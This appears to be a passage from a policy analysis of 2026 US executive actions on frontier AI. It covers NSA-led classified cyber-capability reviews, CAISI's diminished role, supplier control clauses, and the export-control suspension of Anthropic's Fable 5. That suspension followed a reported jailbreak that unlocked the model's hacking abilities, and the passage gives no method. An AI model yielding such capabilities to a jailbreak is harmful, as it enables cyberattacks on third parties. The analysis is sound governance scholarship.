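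### Executive Order 14409

Most of the White House's 2 June order concerns the government's own defences. Section 2 requires CISA to issue binding instructions for protecting civilian federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which AI firms and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order allowed 30 days to set up the clearinghouse. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the launch of what appears to be the same body in mid-July, about two weeks late.

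Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities and a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or finding that a particular model passes it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a critical essay on the order, takes it to cover individual models. The difference may be small in practice, since whoever sets the threshold and runs the test largely determines which models are covered.

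The three lead departments must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, when they design this process. On the determination itself, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other representatives of the Defense Department. The NSA director may also consult NIST but is not required to. The order does not mention CAISI, the government's civilian testing unit.

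The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it.

The same departments had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. Government access lasts "up to 30 days", so five days would also comply. This period comes before the release to trusted partners, and Just Security points out that press accounts wrongly describe it as a 30-day review before public release. The order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner and no limit on how long the partners may have a model to themselves.

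Developers got one explicit protection in section 3(c), which provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protection limits only how officials can interpret section 3, while section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies hold under other laws. The administration could therefore, in the same month, send Anthropic a letter that "effectively banned" two of its models, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* put it. Just Security adds that the disclaimer conceded little, because courts would have blocked a licensing scheme without a statutory basis.

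Section 5 also contains the standard clause that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. A company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would need another law to sue under. The order does not require officials to tell Congress how many models they have designated, or to tell the public anything.

### From 90 days to 30

The order's drafting is unusually well documented because of a leak and accounts from several officials. In early May the White House was considering stronger measures than those in the final order. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) relayed that one proposal included a government review of new models, and that officials had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of their plans the week before. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House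 cyber office was also developing a framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Some officials preferred letting the government see models first without being able to block their release, which is close to what Trump eventually signed.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House invited the heads of five technology companies to a planned first signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, all spoke to him between the previous evening and that morning.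 Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would become licensing.

The leaked draft already contained the NSA-led benchmark, the trusted partners, the voluntary framework and the disclaimer about licensing. It gave the government 90 days of access, which the signed order cut to a maximum of 30 twelve days later. Just Security cites reports that this cut was critical in winning over sceptical companies.

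The companies, or people speaking for them, seem to have had real influence over how heavily the scheme would burden them. There is much less evidence that they influenced who would run it. The NSA's role went through unchanged, and the complaint about agencies that reached Axios came from a technology industry source who asked what expertise the Treasury had in software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury's role may reflect the large part that its secretary, Scott Bessent, had played in AI policy since Mythos arrived.

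Calling this capture would be premature. Nobody has published what Zuckerberg or Musk told the president, and one of the anonymous sources who described the episode thought Trump "just hates regulation" and needed little persuading. Trump had also faced pressure from the other side days earlier, when the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters urged him to make testing mandatory.

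The shorter window also may not be worse for the public. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified, about six models would have been under review at any time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window. A testing team of fixed size could spend the same number of working days on each model either way, because the shorter window would leave it with fewer models to test at once. The longer window mainly adds calendar time, which matters mostly if a test is slow to run or if hospitals and utilities need months to install patches.

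The president made the final choice, so civilian control was never in doubt, but oversight was weaker. A few well-connected people could telephone him about a draft that the public knew of only through leaks. An agency writing an ordinary regulation usually has to publish the proposal and respond to comments on it.

### What the security agencies may demand of suppliers

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. These agencies must adopt the best commercial models without delay, buy from several suppliers, and update their purchasing rules within 120 days.

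Section 2(c) has the most consequences for developers. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement applies to what a supplier could do, regardless of its intent, so an agency could not accept a remote off-switch even from a company that had never used one.

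This rule has a good justification. A commander who relies on a model during an attack cannot risk losing it because the company supplying it changed its mind or was hacked. Developers also update and retire commercial models every few months for ordinary business reasons. But it is unclear how far the clause extends. A model trained to refuse certain requests arguably prevents some uses, while a contract that forbids domestic surveillance restricts use without giving the company any technical power to stop it. The memorandum does not settle either case, although it followed the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over such terms. The clause also weakens an outside check on the government, since a supplier that discovered misuse might still complain but could no longer cut off the system.

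Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. Because the policies span all of section 2, officials could penalize a company whose models they considered ideologically biased as well as one that kept an off-switch. The drafters did not define a pattern or provide for a hearing for the company. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicted that the government would turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements.

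Agency heads can also waive the penalty for up to a year if they need the supplier for national security. The waiver allows in advance for the leniency that the theory of vendor lock-in predicts towards suppliers a government cannot replace. Each agency head must personally report a waiver in writing, within 30 days, to the president's science and national security advisers. This helps the White House control its agencies, but the memorandum does not provide for Congress to receive a copy.

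### Speech, surveillance and the secret annex

Section 2(d) forbids the agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little to existing law, because it covers only surveillance that was already unlawful or unauthorised. If a statute permits an agency to buy location data on Americans and analyse it with a model, the ban does not prohibit it.

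Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations, and the clause gives no outside body a role in checking compliance. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. A memorandum cannot repeal the surveillance statutes, however, and the courts and inspectors general who enforce them keep their powers. Some advocates of AI regulation liked the document. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed its plans to update military AI policy and recruit technical staff.

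A classified annex was due within 90 days, by 3 September. Biden's 2024 memorandum also had one. Outsiders cannot know whether the new annex adds an exception to one of the clauses above, which limits what they can conclude from the public text.

The memorandum also gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until early October to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' models from theft, including distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The government may share threat intelligence, join in mock attacks, help vet the company's staff, and give the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. A private firm would struggle to buy protection of this quality, but accepting it gives a security agency some say in whom the firm employs.

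### What the 2024 memorandum had required

NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes a companion framework listing forbidden uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. NSM-25 was much longer and covered civilian testing as well as military use. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the government's main point of contact for developers on voluntary testing.

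| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | Directives of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | "The Federal Government", with no agency named |
| Cyber tests | Institute leads unclassified tests; NSA develops classified ones in coordination with it | NSA director makes the determination, using a classified benchmark |
| Other dangers | Institute tests for biological, chemical and autonomy risks; Energy Department leads on nuclear risk | Outside the threshold for covered models |
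| Sharing results | Agencies send the institute their results within 30 days | Developers and researchers receive assessments "as appropriate" |

The sharing rule required every agency that tested a model for safety to send its results to the civilian institute, subject to the rules on classified information. That would have given the government a second group of experts who could notice when the NSA's results looked wrong. Neither the order nor NSPM-11 contains a similar requirement. NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Commerce Department, partly because it concerns the agencies' own use of AI, which NSM-25 had also excluded from the institute's responsibilities.

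The contrast with Biden's policy is less sharp than it may seem. The NSA was already developing classified cyber tests under Biden. The institute's testing was voluntary, and the institute had no power to label a model or stop a release. It had to report at least once a year to the president, through his national security adviser, rather than to Congress. Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, before the earliest deadline for building the new testing capabilities, which was 120 days, so nobody knows how well his administration would have carried out the plan.

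### The NSA's emergency powers

The third directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), was issued a week after NSPM-11. It deals with the security of "national security systems", which are mostly the government's classified, military and intelligence networks, and confirms the NSA director as their National Manager. If the director reasonably suspects a serious threat to such a system, he can issue an emergency directive requiring the agency that owns it to take any lawful action to protect it. This power extends to systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. He could presumably order an agency to disconnect an AI model from a classified network.

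Broader rules come from a committee of four, representing the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the White House budget office and the NSA. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The secretary of commerce and the director of CISA can only recommend advisers to it. The NSA supplies the committee's permanent staff, but the NSA director loses some independence, because he must withdraw the standing orders he issued under an earlier directive once the committee has decided which to keep as its own. NIST's standards remain the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise.

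NSPM-12 fits the Computer Security Act of 1987, which left classified systems to the NSA. Executive Order 14409 fits the Act less well because it has the NSA director decide how to categorize models that companies plan to sell to the public, which are not national security systems. The order doesn't violate the Act, which concerned the security of the government's own computers, but it gives the NSA the kind of formal role in judging civilian technology that Congress once tried to limit.

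### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer Trump became more eager to act on AI, though not to regulate it. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. None of the checks it describes involves a security agency. Trump called the standards "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that Trump had ruled out federal regulation.

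Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces Trump's post, which assigns the force to coordinate federal AI efforts and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, infrastructure operators and religious groups. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. The four leaders are split evenly between the security side and civilian agencies, and none is from Commerce.

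Press reports gave more detail from a charter that the White House had not released. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. One question before the force is whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

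Nobody has stated what the force can compel anyone to do. El Cronista noted that Trump's post gave no indication of its authority. Clayton's statutory powers as Director of National Intelligence concern the intelligence agencies, not private companies. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that the force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That would mean relying on the powers of other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. The Justice Department created its own task force in October. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says its duties include coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI and acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The memorandum behind it creates a regular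 channel between prosecutors and that group, though it does not put Clayton in charge of prosecutions. A congressional committee might reasonably ask what passes through that channel.

The force's most substantial public act so far came on 3 December, when its members met the six signatories of the accord. According to the White House account relayed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Trump's announcement had given the force no role in enforcing the accord, but the force now seems to be setting the timetable. The participants also repeated the government's assessment that recent AI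 discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be right, but the statement included no evidence that outsiders could check.

Democrats in Congress objected mainly to the lack of a statute. Hindustan Times quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that the initiative has no durable strategy authorised by Congress. The group exists because of a social media post, so it is easy to abolish and has no legal duty to explain itself to Congress beyond the duties its members already have.

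### Expertise or control of the market

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the May draft of the order, including its 90 days. They conceded that a benchmark the public cannot inspect, together with a government role in choosing trusted partners, would let officials pick winners, and that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one. But they thought the danger from AI-assisted hacking justified these risks. They believed that without an order, the government would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless". An order would at least identify the official responsible. On this reading, the NSA has the job because it knows the most about hacking.

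An essay in Just Security interprets the order's early-access process as a chokepoint, a term it borrows from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for a place in a network where one party can control everyone else's access. The NSA designates a model through a secret procedure. The government and the developer then choose who may use it early, with unpublished criteria and no limit on the length of the early-access period. In this reading, leading developers have a reason to cooperate because trusted-partner status would help them keep out smaller rivals. They also help the agencies write the framework, and that clause of the order mentions no other group. The essay cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

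The text of the order supports most of this description, but offers much less support for the prediction of indefinite control. No clause lets the government keep a model off the market after the access period, so the developer would have to agree to give up public sales while its competitors kept selling. That seems unlikely unless the developer needs something else from the government, such as a contract or relief from an order like the one Anthropic received in June. In that case, the pressure would come from the government's power over contracts and orders, and participation would be voluntary in name only. Just Security itself acknowledges that the order may have no effect.

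The argument from expertise is compatible with much of the criticism. The NSA's skill at breaking into computers is a good reason to let it measure what a model can do, but a weaker reason to let security officials help decide which banks or software firms get the model first, which is partly a question about competition. Rozenshtein himself grew more worried after the June action against Anthropic, and according to Small Wars Journal, he thinks AI governance will remain improvised until Congress legislates.

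Published criteria for trusted partners, with reasons for each choice, would help show which reading is more accurate. In August, the administration told a handful of technology firms that it would not release the framework publicly, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

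## The Commerce Department, the NSA and the testing of frontier models

Before the administration finished that framework in early August, it had forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay one. Those episodes, and the treatment of the Commerce Department's testing centre, are better evidence than the June directives of how officials use their power. The companies made public statements, lawyers described the government's letters, and two senior officials spoke on the record. But almost everything about who argued for what inside the White House comes from anonymous sources.

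### CAISI before and after the June order

CAISI began 2026 as the government's main tester of frontier models. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reports that its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and shifted its focus to competitiveness and foreign threats, complaining that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre still tests models, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists unclassified evaluations of national security risks among its main tasks.

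By the spring of 2026 CAISI also had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations. In March it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, work out how agencies should assess AI tools before and after adopting them (Smith 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and reported that many people consider its small staff some of the best technical talent in Washington. But no law required developers or federal agencies to listen to it.

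In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, but nobody has given an official reason. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, again without explanation, but two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it went on testing models as before.

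Meanwhile, officials were arguing over who should do this work. In mid-May the office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, briefed companies on a draft order that would give intelligence agencies a role in reviewing models before release, according to people who spoke to The Information. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the final version, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some officials reportedly objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied the account, replying only that numerous agencies contribute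 to the president's AI agenda.

The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both civilians, and there is no report that the NSA asked anyone to silence CAISI. The evidence therefore does not support calling the order a defeat of the Commerce Department by the intelligence agencies, but the NSA still gained from it. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government, but outsiders lost the published results that they might have compared with the NSA's conclusions.

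The pause seems to have been incomplete at first. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, roughly equal to an American one released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The instruction may have applied only to American models, or officials may have enforced it loosely. Later that month CAISI's parent agency opened a separate programme to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). So Commerce was still measuring AI, but by November CAISI itself had stopped publishing its research.

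### The nineteen-day shutdown of Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use, on Tuesday 9 June. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration about a jailbreak (a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards). This sequence comes from ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, whose host cautioned that the reasons for what followed were still unclear. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, citing public reports, wrote that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

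According to a source who spoke to Fortune (2026), officials then gave Anthropic an ultimatum that would have barred all foreigners from the models, including its own foreign employees. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality. It argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that people could do the same with other available models, but it did not persuade officials. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company switched off both models for every customer that evening.

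The letter was of a kind that trade lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Export controls normally take the form of published rules that apply to everyone, but the Commerce Department can also write privately to one company and tell it that a particular export now needs a licence. Exports include "deemed exports", in which a foreigner inside the United States receives controlled technology. Mayer Brown's analysis, published as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, reports that Lutnick relied on two legal provisions:

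- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both were a stretch. The department had never treated an AI model, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the code. Mayer Brown adds that a bill now in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power today. This point is weaker, since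 legislators often propose bills to settle a doubt. The lawyers accepted that the danger from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The public regained access to Fable 5, with additional safeguards, on 1 July, after nineteen days without it. Three weeks later, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions. The government never published any of this in the Federal Register, where agencies normally announce rules.

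Reporters disagree about who made the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) put Lutnick first on its list of the people running AI policy, because he had signed the letter. Transformer described him as less influential than Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. It reported that Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, was briefed on it, but neither the test nor the briefing appears to have affected the outcome much. Civilian officials had a second laboratory available in CAISI and largely ignored it, which casts some doubt on the expectation that having one would strengthen them against the NSA.

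Neither account names a general or an intelligence official among those who decided. The decision may even have hurt the NSA, since DiMolfetta reported that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. Civilian control looks secure in this case, because a civilian government restricted a product that its own spy agency was using. This is also some evidence against the idea that governments go easy on suppliers they cannot readily replace. However, how much the interruption affected the NSA is not public, and officials restored access for selected users fairly quickly.

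### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company said it had previewed the model for the government and, at the government's request, would start with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post and said the company had intended to open the model to everyone at once. On 8 July, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the announcement, Altman's post and the Axios report.

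The government published no legal basis for its request to OpenAI, and no letter from the Commerce Department is known. A request needs no statute if the company agrees to it. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and the best route to wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) said that OpenAI acted under pressure and that the government vetted the partners. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, because a company can share a list of customers with the government without giving it a veto.

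In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that the shutdown of Fable was an implicit threat to every other developer and that the programme is now voluntary in name only. The Center is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank closer to the administration's politics, reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's announcement and called the result an involuntary preapproval regime. Just Security had expected courts to block such a regime, but they can do so only if somebody sues, and a company that expects approval within a fortnight has little reason to.

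The two cases differ more than the phrase "de facto licensing" implies. The government used a legal order to withdraw Fable after its public release, in response to a specific report of danger, but delayed the release of GPT-5.6 with only a request. Both happened before the framework existed, so they are evidence of how this administration behaves without settled rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, drew a moderate conclusion in a July interview with Fortune (2026), saying that the government lacked the tools it needed and should have a light but sufficient means of acting.

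### The August framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days, which ended on 1 August. Two days later an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House has not released it, so most descriptions go back to an Axios report based on three unnamed sources. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) gives the main points:

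- The review covers closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, if their capabilities could endanger national security.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt.
- Developers place a new model in a secure environment, where officials from several parts of the government can use it.
- The review lasts 30 days, during which the company's own employees face limits on using the model.
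- The testing process and the framework itself are classified.

DiMolfetta separately reported that the White House told developers about the open-weight exemption, which gives that point some further support. The limit on employees is the most surprising. The order contains nothing like it, and it could slow developers' work, since they use their newest models to write software and do research. The Blaze doesn't explain how strict the limit is, and a single second-hand account is not enough to rely on.

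The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on grounds of danger alone. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours. If anything, open-weight models should be tested more carefully before release. The reasons for leaving them out are practical. The most capable ones are Chinese, and their developers would not submit them to the NSA. They also trailed the frontier. CAISI put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind in May, and GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. If hacking ability lags by a similar amount, which these general comparisons do not establish, reviewing closed models gives defenders a few months before anybody can download something similar.

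Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers have seen the framework but few open-source developers have. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. Exempt developers cannot tell where the exemption stops without reading the text. For example, a firm that offered a model through its own service in March and released the weights in June would want to know whether the March version needed a review. CBS News found in September that the framework was still unpublished. A month later, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

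About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by the start of August, according to Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, who did not break the figure down by model. The list of organisations grew out of the improvised arrangements of June and July, and no public evidence shows whether the framework kept, enlarged or replaced it.

Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, gave the clearest public account of what the agency wants. "We want access to all the models," he told an intelligence conference in Maryland, according to DiMolfetta. This could mean using a model through the company's service like any other customer, running a copy on government computers, or testing an unreleased version. Kosiba did not say which, did not name the companies, and did not say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model. His remark is therefore good evidence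 of the agency's ambition, but not evidence that the review programme was working. He also promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of models complied with the law, but those people would be the NSA's own staff, so the checks would be internal control rather than civilian oversight.

### Export controls as a standing threat

In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, described the Fable shutdown as a precedent. Speaking to The Information the day after the force's first full meeting, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another. *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents his remarks as a vow to use such tools against companies that do not cooperate with the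 government.

Michael's account of June is also blunter than the earlier reports. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned of the jailbreak, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. Counting back from 5:21, the refusal would have come at about 3:20 that Friday afternoon. That timing fits Fortune's account of frantic calls, but Fortune's source described Anthropic as disputing how serious the problem was, while Michael described it as refusing to cooperate. The letter would not settle which description is right, since Anthropic says the letter lacked details.

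To justify the tool, Michael cited earlier limits on exporting encryption. That precedent supports him less than it seems to, because the government lost most of those controls after years of pressure from industry and the courts. While they lasted, the rules also specified which key lengths companies could export, whereas Anthropic had no equivalent figure to check before it released Fable.

Michael has no legal power over export controls, which the Commerce Department administers. But Stan reports that, within the task force, Michael is responsible for the government's relationship with the AI laboratories and for how they report incidents. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute managed that relationship. The person in charge of it is still a civilian, as Michael is a political appointee, but he works for the military's main buyer of AI. A developer negotiating a contract with the Pentagon may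 find it hard to refuse his other requests.

CAISI lost more standing that autumn. In late September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which probably explains the centre's new name, CAISSI. In November two former officials told AP, in a story republished by ABC News, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, told AP that putting Clayton and Michael in charge frames model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. This is close to what securitisation theory describes,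 although Toh was criticising the appointments and had no inside knowledge of how the two men were using them.

### Five questions about the review process

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepted that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and asked whether the review works as a governed process or simply reserves discretion for the White House. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the review. The table applies these questions to the framework and to the two cases from the summer, using only public information.

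| | August framework, as reported | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Closed models above a secret threshold | Two models named in a private letter | One model, by request |
| For how long? | 30 days; rules for extension unknown | No limit set; 19 days for Fable, over 30 for Mythos | No limit announced; about two weeks |
| Who gets access? | Unknown; no published criteria | Partners exempted by a second letter | Partners whose names OpenAI gave the government |
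| What appeal? | None known | Negotiation, or a lawsuit | None known |
| What is published? | Nothing | Nothing by the government | Nothing by the government |

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. Officials could publish the types of capability that trigger a review and keep the tests secret. Some bills use a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used in training, often 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. De Mooy thinks this is useful only as a first screen, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year. If training becomes four times as efficient, an equally capable model will need 0.5 × 10²⁶ next year and fall below the threshold. A capability test such as the NSA's avoids this problem, but developers can't run a secret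 test on their own models.

The 30-day limit is the most definite part of the framework. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 ended within 30 days, but those on Mythos 5 lasted longer. Outsiders don't know when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when the limit passes. De Mooy proposes letting the developer release the model at that point unless the government invokes a named legal power and explains why. This would give the agency a reason to finish on time, because it currently faces no consequences for a slow review.

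De Mooy considers the list of approved organisations the least examined part of the process and possibly the most important. An organisation on the list can repair its systems or build products weeks before its competitors. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Conner imagined the government giving early access to one political party's national committee and refusing it to the other. There is no sign that this has happened, but it would be difficult to detect without a published list or criteria.

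The lack of an appeal matters most for small developers. Anthropic could reach cabinet members by phone, and it had enough customers for the shutdown to make news. A firm without those advantages would have to guess at the evidence against it. De Mooy wants written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and an appeal to a different authority. Export-control law helps less than she suggests, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual rules that let courts review agency actions. An Anthropic customer, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, has sued anyway, arguing that the government exceeded its powers.

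De Mooy also asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and for prompt notice of any restriction. None of this would reveal how a test works. If officials fail to report, she wants consequences such as a duty to notify an inspector general and, eventually, the expiry of the programme.

Publicly available information about the framework partly answers the questions about coverage and duration but does not answer the other three. The big developers might score the framework better because they have read it, as might some members of Congress if officials have briefed them in secret. The test is limited because it measures what particular people can find out, not how good the reviews are. The NSA could be testing models carefully and fairly and still do badly on all five questions, and outsiders could not distinguish its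 testing from a process run on favours.

### The case for early access and some secrecy

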